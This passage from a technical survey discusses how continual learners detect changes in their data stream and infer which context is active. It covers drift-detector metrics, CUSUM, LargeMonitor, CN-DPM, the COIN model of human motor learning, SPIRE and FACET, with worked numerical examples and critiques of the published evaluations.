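A change detector can miss a change, report it too late or raise a false alarm. The learner can also misread a correct alarm, for example by treating a dirty camera lens as a new environment. Because no test is guaranteed to detect every small change, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) prioritises limiting false alarms.

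Researchers usually score detectors by precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of changes the detector finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors and showed why recall alone is not enough to judge a detector. One detector, GMA, had a recall of at least 0.97 for every type of change they tried, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

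### Slow changes and repeating changes

Many detectors compare the newest data with slightly older data, so their baseline moves with the stream. Suppose a measurement's mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per observation. Two adjacent windows of 100 observations then differ by 0.1 standard deviations on average, which is less than the random error in the comparison (0.14). Each comparison is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, however long the rise continues. A detector that kept the first 100 observations as a fixed reference would measure a difference of about 0.9 by observation 1,000, more than six times the random error.

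*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) implements both designs and uses the fixed reference for an online shop's data. But a fixed reference goes out of date after a real change, so the learner has to decide when to replace it.

Where a detector splits its data also matters. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives an example in which the mean climbs in steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the stream in the middle produces two halves whose means differ by only about 5, and neither half resembles the data at the start or the end. If the split is moved towards one end, the shorter part represents that end better, but the longer part represents the other end worse.

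Cerqueira and colleagues inserted changes into seven real datasets, either suddenly or over a transition period. Most detectors did worse on the gradual versions. ADWIN, a popular method that compares the older and newer parts of a window, had a recall of 0.55 when the input features were suddenly reordered and 0.10 when the reordering was gradual.

Change detectors can also miss cycles. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove that comparing two adjacent sliding windows cannot reveal a pattern that repeats once per window length, even with unlimited data, because each window always contains one full cycle. This can help a detector ignore routine variation. In pressure readings from a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged a leak. The one-week window would be the wrong choice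 for a continual learner that should treat weekdays and weekends as separate contexts.

### Learners that recover before the alarm

A loss also changes because the learner is changing. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from every example and replaces trees that have become unreliable. A separate CUSUM test monitored the forest's errors. In a simulation, the researchers suddenly moved the correct boundary between two classes and varied the size of the move.

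| Immediate rise in the error rate | Changes that CUSUM missed (threshold 25) |
|---|---|
| Less than 11 points | all |
| 33 points | 8% |
| 50 points | 96% |

The largest changes were among the hardest to detect. After a rise of 50 points, CUSUM needs about 50 observations at the new error rate to reach the threshold, and the forest usually recovered before then. A threshold of 8 reliably detected changes of more than 15 points, but produced far too many false alarms once the data were noisy.

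Ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, and replacing trees accounted for most of the rest. Despite its small effect on error, replacing trees made changes much harder to detect. With a threshold of 50 and a rise of 33 points, CUSUM detected none of 100 changes when the forest could replace trees and 49 when it could not.

Missing a change that the model has already adapted to does little harm if the only goal is current accuracy, but a continual learner may have overwritten what it learned in the old context while adapting. The checkpoint test of Titsias and colleagues avoids missing such changes by scoring data with an old copy of the model.

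*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the losses of the model as it adapts. Its method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current model's expected loss exceeds an upper bound on the original model's. This is a sensible way to check whether an adapting model still works, but a context can change completely without triggering the alarm.

### New answers to the same inputs

Suppose a company decides that emails it used to file under "sales" now belong under "support". The emails look the same as before, so no test on the inputs can detect the change. As *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains, detectors that work without labels assume that inputs and correct answers tend to change together. Here they don't, so only feedback, such as corrected labels, would reveal the new rule. In some settings, a learner can also get feedback by taking an action that tests which context it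 is in.

Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark includes this case. The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes. ABCD(X) uses only inputs, while SEED, one of the best detectors overall, uses a classifier's errors and so needs labels.

| Change | ABCD(X), inputs only | SEED, classifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Input features reordered | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Examples with high values of one feature removed | 0.02 | 0.24 |
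| Some examples of one class removed | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| One class relabelled as another | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the zeros to the fact that the detector cannot use labels. That fully explains the last row. But removing examples of a class also changes the mix of inputs, so ABCD(X) missed a detectable change in the middle two rows. SEED does use labels, but its scores were modest throughout.

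### Noise and faulty sensors

Sometimes the data get worse while the correct rule stays the same. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of examples in a two-class problem, and then an annotator starts mislabelling one example in five. The measured error rate rises to 23%. A loss-based test will correctly detect a change, but the model's old rule is still the best one available. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, point out that updating the model in this case can make it worse.

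Detectors that work without labels have a similar weakness. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes false alarms as their main drawback, because noise is hard to tell from a real change in the distribution. Waiting for more data helps with a brief disturbance, such as glare on a lens, but it also delays the alarm. Waiting doesn't help with a sensor that slowly wears out, because the altered readings persist, just as they would in a new context. Whether the learner should adapt then depends on whether someone will repair the sensor, and the learner can't tell that from the readings.

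### The cost of a wrong alarm

Vaquet and Hinder measured how detection errors affect the learner. They generated 500 streams from each of four simulators, with one sudden change per stream, and combined three classifiers with three detectors. The classifiers kept learning throughout each stream and restarted from scratch after an alarm. In 26 of the 36 combinations of stream type, classifier and detector, streams with more false alarms had significantly higher prediction error. In 23 of the 36, streams where the first alarm came longer after the change had higher error.

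Even correct alarms could be harmful when the change was mild. On the SEA simulator, classifiers had higher error after a correct alarm than when the detector missed the change or when they had no detector. Resetting after an alarm discards everything the classifier knows, so a continual learner that adds a module instead would probably lose less. These experiments measured only current accuracy, not whether the classifiers remembered the old context.

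Better accuracy does not prove that a detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that nobody knows the true change points in most real streams, so researchers often judge a detector by whether it improves the model. But frequent retraining on recent data can help whether or not anything has changed. On 11 streams, most of them real, a random forest that simply retrained on all past data at regular intervals had a median rank of 3 among more than 20 methods, compared with 2 for the adaptive random forest, which has built-in detectors.

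### Separate signals for separate changes

A learner can respond more selectively if it monitors more than one signal. *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEEDS, a method that uses two signals. LEEDS maintains a shared model, as a starting point for learning new contexts quickly, and a current model adapted to the present context.

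To detect a switch of context, LEEDS calculates the current model's loss on each new batch of labelled examples before training on it. A loss above a threshold means a switch. To detect unfamiliar inputs, it uses an energy score,

$$s(x) = \log\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the network's raw output for class $k$, before conversion to probabilities. Familiar inputs tend to produce a large output for some class. Outputs of 5, 0 and 0 give a score of 5.0, while 1, 0 and 0 give 1.6. A low score means that the input probably doesn't resemble the pretraining data.

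The two signals lead to different updates:

| | Loss is low (same context) | Loss is high (new context) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Train the current model only | Restart from the shared model, then update the shared model once |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Train both models | Restart from the shared model, then keep updating it as more data arrive |

The shared model therefore learns faster when the inputs are unfamiliar and changes little when they are familiar, which preserves what it learned in pretraining.

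In one experiment, Sow and colleagues pretrained the model on handwritten characters from many alphabets, then gave it a stream that also included digits and pictures of clothing. Each new batch had a 90% chance of coming from the same context as the last. LEEDS classified 82.9% of the clothing images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the next best method, which detected switches by comparing successive losses. On two other benchmarks, LEEDS detected switches with precision and recall above 91%. Removing the energy signal lowered performance by about 4%.

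The loss threshold matters. A good starting value is the loss of random guessing, which is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ for ten classes. Values from 1.5 to 2.3 worked well. At 0.5, about a third of the alarms were false, and at 5 the method found only 38% of the switches. (The published table labels these figures as recall and precision respectively, but that contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the column headings are probably reversed.)

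Switches were easy to notice in these streams because benchmarks of this type usually assign class labels at random in each context, so after a switch the old model does little better than guessing. Sow and colleagues also prove that detection gets harder as contexts become more similar, although similar contexts are easier to learn from a shared starting point. The energy score only separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so it could stay low through a change from one unfamiliar domain to another. A burst of wrong labels would raise the loss just as a new context does.

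### How LargeMonitor detects and diagnoses changes

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is meant to identify both when a change happens and what caused it. The system runs alongside a continual learner and combines a detector built on a frozen encoder with a multimodal model, which can process images and text.

The detector passes each new batch of images through the encoder, a vision model called DINOv3. Because the encoder is frozen, the learner's own training cannot move the signal, which removes the problem that Minato and colleagues describe. A buffer holds the features of the most recent images, and the newest replace the oldest. The detector then compares the batch with the buffer by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of features vary in the same directions:

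$$C_t = \frac{\|\bar F_t\,\bar F_M^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|\bar F_t^{\top}\bar F_t\|_F\;\|\bar F_M^{\top}\bar F_M\|_F}$$

Each row of $\bar F_t$ holds the features of one image in the batch, minus the batch average, and $\bar F_M$ does the same for the buffer. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the published formula, the product in the numerator is defined only if the batch and the buffer contain the same number of images. The version here compares their covariances, as the paper describes, and works for any sizes. The score is 1 if the two patterns of variation match and 0 if they share no direction. If the buffer varies equally in two directions and the batch in only one of them, the score is 0.71.

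Because the averages are subtracted, a change that shifted every feature vector by the same amount would not affect the score at first. The score could fall only once the buffer contained both old and new images.

A version of CUSUM then adds up drops in similarity:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\tilde\mu_t - C_t) - \kappa_d\,\tilde\sigma_t\right)$$

Here $\tilde\mu_t$ is the median of recent scores and $\tilde\sigma_t$ is their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. These barely change after a single odd batch, unlike a mean and standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $\kappa_h\tilde\sigma_t$, then resets.

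Suppose the median is 0.80, the deviation is 0.02, $\kappa_d = 0.5$ and $\kappa_h = 8$, so the threshold is 0.16. A batch with a similarity of 0.79 adds nothing, while one at 0.70 adds 0.09, so two in a row at 0.70 trigger an alarm. But the buffer and the median both adapt to the stream, so a slow enough change could go undetected, as with any sliding baseline.

After an alarm, the system selects the images in the current batch that are farthest from the buffer and gives them to the multimodal model, usually Qwen3.6-Flash. It prompts the model to identify the cause as new classes, a new domain, corrupted data or noise. The learner can then respond differently to each, for instance by adding a module for new classes or skipping corrupted batches.

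### How well LargeMonitor works

Yuan and colleagues plot the similarity scores for streams with separate classes, overlapping classes and changing domains, and report that the detector found the boundaries in all of them. They also give a "cumulative regret" for detection errors, without a formula, where zero means perfect detection. These are the scores for the largest encoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, and a buffer of 512:

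| $\kappa_h$ | ImageNet-R, separate classes | ImageNet-Sketch, separate classes | Tiny ImageNet, overlapping classes | CORe50, changing domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 159 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 11 | 47 | 6 | 1 |

Yuan and colleagues say the detector's threshold does not need tuning for each dataset. A threshold of 6 or 8 works fairly well across the datasets, but no single value is best for all of them. An engineer must also choose $\kappa_d$, the buffer size and the encoder.

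The choice of encoder mattered most on CORe50, which shows the same objects in different surroundings. Only the largest encoder reached a score of zero there, and the best scores of the three smaller ones were 3, 5 and 7. With separate classes, even the smallest encoder, with 21 million parameters, reached zero. A buffer of 64 images made detection much worse. The paper gives both 512 and 1,024 as the best buffer size, and 512 was enough except when the domain changed.

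To test diagnosis, Yuan and colleagues built a stream of ten stages. Each odd-numbered stage introduces ten new classes as ordinary photographs. The next stage shows the same classes either as drawings and other renditions (stages 2, 6 and 10) or with corruption such as noise or blur (stages 4 and 8). Of the nine changes between stages, four are therefore labelled as new classes, three as domain shifts and two as corruption.

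All four changes labelled "new class" are mixed, because the images also change back from renditions or corrupted pictures to clean photographs when the new classes appear. No stage contains a false alarm, so the stream doesn't test whether the multimodal model would recognise one.

Yuan and colleagues report that the detector found every boundary in this stream. They show one correct diagnosis, of a change in artistic style, and define a measure of diagnosis accuracy but give no figure for it. Always answering "new classes" would be right for four of the nine changes (44%), so accuracy would have to be well above that for the diagnoses to be useful.

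The LargeMonitor paper does report the effect on the learner, which was MVP, the prompt-based method described earlier, with 2,000 stored images. LargeMonitor raised MVP's average accuracy during the stream from 80.5% to 82.1%. Final accuracy rose only from 82.1% to 82.2%, which is within the margin of error. According to the text, the gain came from an "oracle" version, which normally means that the learner was given the true cause of each change, but according to the table's caption, it came from LargeMonitor's own diagnoses. The table also doesn't include a learner that detects changes but responds to all of them in the same way, so the gain might come from detection alone.

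On the Si-Blurry benchmark, LargeMonitor supplied only the boundaries, and MVP temporarily changed its number of gradient steps after each one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Stored images | Measure | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | During the stream | +1.7 | −0.6 | +3.2 |
| None | Final | −1.6 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| 500 | During the stream | +1.5 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
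| 500 | Final | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2,000 | During the stream | +1.8 | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| 2,000 | Final | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.0 |

Most of these changes are small improvements. Without stored images, MVP with LargeMonitor finished at 63.1% on CIFAR-100, whereas SinglePrompt reached 87.5% on the same benchmark without detecting any changes. The comparison also lacks a control learner that changes its number of steps at random or regular times. Such a control would show whether correct timing matters, a doubt Gower-Winter and colleagues raise about judging detectors by accuracy.

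The detection results have a similar gap. An alarm counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance window around the true boundary, but the paper does not give the window's width or a rate of false alarms. If the window extends before the boundary, an early false alarm could count as a success. Cerqueira and colleagues do not count early alarms as correct for artificially inserted changes, since there is nothing to detect beforehand. Vaquet and Hinder did count them, because resetting a model just before a change has almost the same effect as resetting it just after, and found that the choice barely affected their conclusions.

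All the tests use images, and several of the benchmarks derive from ImageNet. DINOv3's pretraining data may include similar or even identical pictures, which would make their contexts easier to separate. Medical scans or factory images would be a harder test. Running a very large encoder on every batch also takes a lot of computation, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out use on small devices and on robots that must react in real time. The detector never uses labels, so if the same images came to require different answers, it would miss the change and the multimodal model would never be run to diagnose it.

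## Working out which context is active

An alarm from a change detector shows that the context has changed, but not whether the learner already knows the new one. The run-length method has the same limitation, because it treats every context as new. Suppose a shop's search data alternate between summer and winter for five years, and a detector finds every change. A learner that starts a new module after each alarm will end up with ten modules and learn about swimsuits from scratch five times. A learner that always returns to an existing module makes the opposite mistake, because it trains its summer module on coats in the first winter.

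To avoid both mistakes, the learner needs a probability for each context it knows and for the possibility that the present one is new.

### Dirichlet process mixtures

A mixture model treats each example as coming from one of several contexts. A Dirichlet process mixture is a version that doesn't fix the number of contexts in advance. If the learner has seen $n$ examples and assigned $N_k$ of them to context $k$, the next example has a prior probability of $N_k/(n+\alpha)$ of coming from context $k$ and $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ of coming from a new one. The number $\alpha$, the concentration parameter, sets how readily the model adds contexts. Once the example arrives, the learner multiplies each prior probability by how well that context explains the example:

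$$\rho_k \propto N_k\, p(x, y \mid k), \qquad \rho_{\text{new}} \propto \alpha\, p(x, y \mid \text{new})$$

Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020) applied this rule to neural networks in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*. Their method, CN-DPM, gives each context an expert made of two networks, a classifier that estimates $p(y \mid x)$ and a generative model that estimates how probable the input is in that context. The product of these estimates is the likelihood $p(x, y \mid k)$. For a new context, the method uses an untrained expert with random weights.

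Suppose there are two experts with counts of 60 and 40, and $\alpha = 5$. The table works through two possible next examples:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, or $\alpha$ | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Likelihood of a familiar example | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Count × likelihood | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Probability | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of an unfamiliar example | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
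| Count × likelihood | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

For the familiar example, the learner drops the "new" option, rescales the other two probabilities to 0.07 and 0.93, and trains each existing expert on the example, weighted by that expert's probability. The counts become 60.07 and 40.93.

For the unfamiliar example, the "new" option has the highest probability. A network trained on a single example would overfit badly, so the learner stores the example in a short-term memory. When this memory is full, at 500 or 1,000 examples, the learner pauses the stream, trains a new expert on the stored examples until it converges, and empties the memory. This method assumes that all the stored examples come from the same context, so if two new contexts alternated quickly, one expert would be trained on both.

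At test time there is no label, so the generative models alone determine how much weight each expert's prediction gets. Lee and colleagues avoided training a single network to choose the expert, because that network would also forget.

### How many contexts to create

The results depend heavily on $\alpha$. On Split MNIST, which has five contexts, Lee and colleagues found:

| $\log\alpha$ | Experts created | Accuracy | Parameters |
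|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.0% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 524,000 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 93.5% | 1,440,000 |

Too few experts ruin accuracy, while too many mainly waste memory.

These values are very different from the $\alpha$ of 5 in the example above because the likelihood of an image combines hundreds of pixels, so the likelihoods of two experts can differ by an enormous factor. With $\log\alpha = -400$, the learner sets an example aside only if an untrained network assigns it a likelihood more than $e^{400}$ times higher than any existing expert does, even before allowing for the counts. A count of 12,000, about the size of one context here, raises the required ratio by a factor of only $e^{9.4}$. The counts therefore hardly matter, and $\alpha$ works like a detector's threshold for how badly the known contexts must fit.

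Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ in their classification experiments so that the number of experts matched the number of contexts. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can discover this number by itself. Lee and colleagues argue that an engineer could tune $\alpha$ on part of the data, such as the handwritten letters a to m, and keep that value for n to z if the letters differ from one another by similar amounts. That seems reasonable for letters, but a stream can contain both subtle and drastic changes.

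The model also has no upper limit on the number of contexts. Under the prior alone, the expected number keeps growing slowly, reaching roughly $\alpha\log(1 + n/\alpha)$ after $n$ examples. With $\alpha = 5$, that is about 15 contexts after 100 examples, 38 after 10,000 and 61 after a million.

In practice, returning contexts caused little growth in the model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the five Split MNIST contexts ten times, the number of parameters rose from 524,000 to 616,000, which is about one extra expert. A learner that started afresh at every change would have created 50 experts.

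If the learner creates duplicate experts, it can remove them later. Lee and colleagues deliberately set $\alpha$ too high and got seven experts. They compared how the experts scored the same data. Whenever two experts had a similarity above 0.9, they deleted the one with the smaller count and added its count to the other's. This left five experts and lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.0%.

### What CN-DPM achieved

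On Split MNIST, CN-DPM scored 93.2%, compared with 85.7% for replay with 500 stored images. It did just as well when each context blended gradually into the next. However, Split MNIST's class labels reveal the context during training. When two contexts shared the same ten labels (MNIST followed by photographs of house numbers), CN-DPM beat replay by only 0.4 percentage points, scoring 94.5% to replay's 94.1%.

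Harder images exposed a weakness. Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five contexts, and CIFAR-100 into twenty:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the right expert, just after learning its context | 88.2% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy of the right expert, at the end | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| How often the generative models identify the right context | 48.2% | 31.1% |
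| Overall accuracy | 45.2% | 20.1% |

Using separate modules as experts prevented almost all forgetting, but the learner usually couldn't infer which context was active, and therefore which expert to use.

### COIN, a model of human motor learning

People have to infer contexts too, for instance when they pick up a carton without knowing how full it is. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) proposed a model of this inference, COIN (from "contextual inference"), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*. COIN can keep adding contexts, as CN-DPM can, but it also takes account of which context was active a moment earlier, so it can learn that contexts tend to persist or that one often follows another.

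Each memory in COIN holds an estimate for one context, such as the weight of a full carton. On each trial, the model does the following:

1. Before the movement, it combines its expectations from the last trial with any visible cue to give each context a probability.
2. It averages the actions that the memories recommend, weighted by these probabilities.
3. After the movement, it uses the feedback to revise the probabilities. It then updates every memory in proportion to the revised probability of its context, and creates a new memory if a new context has become probable enough.

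Suppose one memory specifies a force of 2 newtons and another specifies 6, and their contexts have probabilities of 75% and 25%. The model applies the weighted average, 3 newtons. If the carton turns out to be heavy and the probabilities shift to 10% and 90%, the model will apply 5.6 newtons on the next lift, even if neither memory has changed. Heald and colleagues call this "apparent learning", as opposed to "proper learning", which changes the memories. Performance can likewise drop because of a wrong guess about the context while the old memory is intact.

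### Evidence for COIN

In the first experiment, people reached for a target while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand to one side. After 125 trials with this force, they had 15 with the opposite force, which cancelled most of what they had learned. In the final phase, the robot kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard the person pushed sideways. People briefly went back to compensating for the first force, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery, although nothing in this phase had taught them to.

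The older dual-rate model can also produce this effect. It has no contexts, only one memory that learns and fades quickly and another that learns and fades slowly. To tell the two models apart, Heald and colleagues gave a second group two trials with the original force near the start of the final phase. The dual-rate model predicts a recovery that soon fades, whereas COIN predicts a strong, lasting one because the two trials are good evidence that the first context has returned. The recovery lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted the data better for six of the eight people in each group, even after a penalty for having seven adjustable parameters instead of five.

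A second experiment tested whether people update several memories at once. Twenty-four people learned two contexts, each with its own visual cue and direction of force. The researchers then measured how much a single trial changed the memory for the first context. The change was largest when both the cue and the force matched that context, intermediate when only one did, and smallest when neither did. Before training, the combination of cue and force had made no significant difference.

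This pattern fits COIN but isn't conclusive, because each measurement is an average over several trials. A learner that picked one context at random, according to the probabilities, and updated only that context's memory would produce the same averages. In *Structuring the World*, a review that shares an author with the COIN paper, Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that COIN's prediction seems to contradict the standard neuroscience view that only one memory is updated or recalled at a time. They add that nobody yet knows which neural circuits infer the context.

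With the parameters fitted to these 40 people, COIN also reproduced the results of earlier experiments without further adjustment. One of these results is that people adapt faster to a force they have experienced before. In COIN, this happens because people consider that context more probable the second time, not because the memory itself changes faster.

Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, simulated a simplified COIN model to see how it handles poor information. The model switched contexts immediately when it had a reliable cue and slowly when it didn't. When it had no reliable cue and the feedback was noisy, some simulated participants missed the change. Change detectors can also respond late or miss a change when information is poor.

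### Explanations without context inference

*Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022) offers a simpler account, based on the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which each cue has a strength and the strengths of all the cues present add up to a prediction. After each trial, the strengths change in proportion to the error in that prediction. A cue can therefore trigger a movement without the learner estimating the probability of a context. The paper acknowledges that this account does not explain spontaneous recovery or faster relearning. Explaining these without contexts requires additions such as several memories with different learning rates. Heald and colleagues found that such models could not reproduce the lasting recovery in their first experiment.

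Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, instead use a model from control engineering. One component reacts quickly to errors, another estimates any lasting disturbance, and a third learns slowly from that estimate. In this model, behaviour changes suddenly when control passes from one component to another, for example when the cursor disappears from the screen. An abrupt change in behaviour therefore does not by itself prove that someone has inferred a new context.

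COIN's updating rule could still be useful for machines even if people don't use it. When the guess about context is wrong, the rule changes several memories slightly, whereas an all-or-nothing choice would train the wrong memory at full strength. The disadvantage is that every memory keeps changing a little, including those for inactive contexts.

### Acting to find out the context

Sometimes different contexts look identical until the learner acts. In *SPIRE*, Jia, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a controller that performs small test actions in such cases. They tried it on three simulated problems: moving a point to a target, posing an arm with three joints, and holding a body still against a hidden force. Each stream had five 640-step phases, in the order A, B, X, C, A. In the first problem, the target was to the right in A, above in B, to the left in X, and diagonally up and to the right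 in C. The controller received no context labels or boundaries and couldn't see the target. Each phase started from the same resting position.

For each context it has stored, SPIRE predicts the result of every action and keeps a running average of the error:

$$E_t = 0.9\,E_{t-1} + 0.1\,e_t$$

It then calculates how far this average is above the context's usual error, in units of that error's normal variation. If $S_i$ is the result for context $i$ (or zero, if the average is below the usual error), the probability of the context is proportional to $e^{-S_i}$. Suppose two contexts both have a usual error of 0.10 and a normal variation of 0.05. If their running averages are now 0.12 and 0.30, then $S$ is 0.4 for the first and 4 for the second, and the first has a probability of 97%. Comparing each context with its own usual error keeps a noisy context from looking wrong merely because its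 errors are always large.

SPIRE doesn't switch contexts on these probabilities alone. It runs a test if another context fits better for long enough, or if none fits. It also runs one when it is in a well-learned context and the body returns to the resting position, where observations cannot distinguish the contexts. In the test, it pushes in one direction and then the opposite one along each axis, for up to 24 steps, and records which pushes improve the outcome. With a target to the right, pushing right helps, pushing left hurts, and pushing up or down makes little difference. We can write this "signature" as (1, 0). SPIRE pauses learning during these routine tests to avoid overwriting a stored skill while the context is still uncertain.

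If the signature matches a stored one, SPIRE goes back to that context. Otherwise it creates a new one, up to a total of six, and looks for two old skills that might help. It adds the signatures of each pair of stored contexts and checks whether the sum points in the same direction as the new signature. In simplified form, the signatures are:

| Context | Signature |
|---|---|
| A (right) | (1, 0) |
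| B (up) | (0, 1) |
| X (left) | (−1, 0) |
| C (up and right) | (1, 1) |

A and B add up to (1, 1), which matches C exactly. B and X give (−1, 1), which is at right angles to C, and A and X cancel out. SPIRE therefore uses the skill from A for horizontal movement and the skill from B for vertical movement. It also trains a small correction for the new context and keeps protected copies of the old skills fixed.

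### How well SPIRE works

Jia and colleagues ran eight streams for each of the three problems. SPIRE put A, B, X and C into four separate contexts, and when A returned, it reused A's original context for 98.3% of the steps. In C, it reached the target score after 66 steps on average, about 40% fewer than the 109 needed by an identical controller with no earlier experience.

To check the cause, they removed individual skills just after SPIRE had selected them for C. Removing A's skill or B's skill lowered early performance in every stream, but removing X's had no effect. This is much better evidence of reuse than a high score alone, since experience in earlier contexts could have raised the score in other ways.

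Jia and colleagues also compared SPIRE with seven other methods, including replay, versions of EWC, and an older controller that selects modules by their prediction errors. Two of the seven were given the start time of each phase, so the main comparison used the other five. SPIRE's earlier experience raised its score in C by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of the five, chosen separately for each stream, gained 0.058. SPIRE gained more in 20 of the 24 streams, but in only five of the eight streams with the hidden force.

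Remembering A was a less demanding test. A plain recurrent network, with no protection against forgetting, lost only 6% to 9% of its score when A returned, and soon did better than before. SPIRE lost 3.5% at first on the hidden-force problem and improved slightly on the other two. These streams cause too little forgetting to test how well SPIRE would protect its skills in a harder case.

The problems also suit SPIRE's design. C is exactly the sum of A and B, the kind of combination SPIRE looks for. There are only four contexts, each lasts for hundreds of steps, and changes happen only when the body returns to its resting position, where SPIRE runs its tests. A gradual change in the middle of a movement would be harder to handle. Testing can also make the arm push the wrong way for a few steps, which is harmless in simulation, but a similar error might be dangerous for a car on an icy road.

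### Separating the context from the computation

In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025) also reuse old skills, but combine them in sequence. They used six tasks from neuroscience experiments. In one, the learner sees a direction, remembers it, and responds towards it. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. The two tasks share every stage except the last, so a learner that recognises the stages can reuse most of what it knows.

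A "what" system infers the current stage, and a "how" system carries out the computation. The "what" system is a probabilistic model that learns the stages and the order in which each task goes through them. It learns from one trial at a time and adds a new stage when it encounters something unfamiliar. The "how" system is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. Its weights are a combination of small components, one for each stage:

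$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, W_z$$

Here $p_t(z)$ is the probability that stage $z$ is active at time $t$. If the "what" system assigns a probability of 90% to the "remember" stage, the component for remembering has 90% of the total weight.

The "what" system learned the six tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, because it keeps running statistics that summarise all the past data, much as MOCA does with its linear layer. It described the tasks about as well as a model with the true parameters. Shan and colleagues report that the combined system forgot less than a network trained with EWC and could learn a new combination of familiar stages from a few examples.

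However, the "what" system receives a label for the current task, in training and at test, and infers only the stage. It sometimes needs this label, because the inputs at response time are the same whether the correct response is towards the remembered direction or away from it. The system therefore solves an easier problem than a learner with no context labels.

### Inferring the context from one input

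COIN and SPIRE can collect evidence over several steps because their contexts persist. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and each observation is twice as probable under the right one. One observation gives the right context a probability of only 67%. Ten independent observations give it odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. The drawback is a delay after each change while the evidence builds up.

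This isn't possible in the usual tests of class-incremental learning, where test images from all the contexts come in random order. The previous image doesn't help identify the context of the next one, so the learner has to guess the context from a single input.

FACET, the method in *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026), chooses the context in which the model is most certain of its answer. It adds one shared adapter to a frozen encoder and changes how the adapter transforms its features depending on the context. A small extra classifier gives probabilities for the classes in each context, and FACET picks the context whose probabilities have the lowest entropy. For example, if the probabilities are 95/5 for the two classes of one context and 60/40 for those of another, the entropies are 0.20 and 0.67, so FACET picks the first. This rule can pick the wrong context, because a classifier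 that has to call a truck either a cat or a dog may still strongly prefer one of them.

Fu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 10, 20 or 50 contexts. They then tested the same trained models with the guessed context, the true one, a random one, and one that was always wrong:

| | 10 contexts | 20 contexts | 50 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the guess was right | 53.8% | 49.1% | 15.2% |
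| Accuracy with the guessed context | 80.7% | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy with the true context | 86.4% | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy with a random context | 78.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy with a wrong context | 77.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |

The guesses about the active context were far better than chance, but with 50 contexts they were no more useful than random ones. A wrong guess does limited harm because FACET's final classifier still chooses among all 200 classes. With 10 or 20 contexts, FACET also combines its prediction with one made without the adapter, which reduces the effect of a wrong guess.

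Separating the contexts during training helped more than guessing them at test time. With 20 contexts, a version of FACET whose adapter treated all contexts alike reached 65.4%. The full version reached 75.8% even when given random contexts at test time, and correct guesses added only a few points. But FACET is given the context boundaries during training, so a learner on an unlabelled stream would have to find them itself or separate the contexts some other way.

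## When units in a shared network specialise

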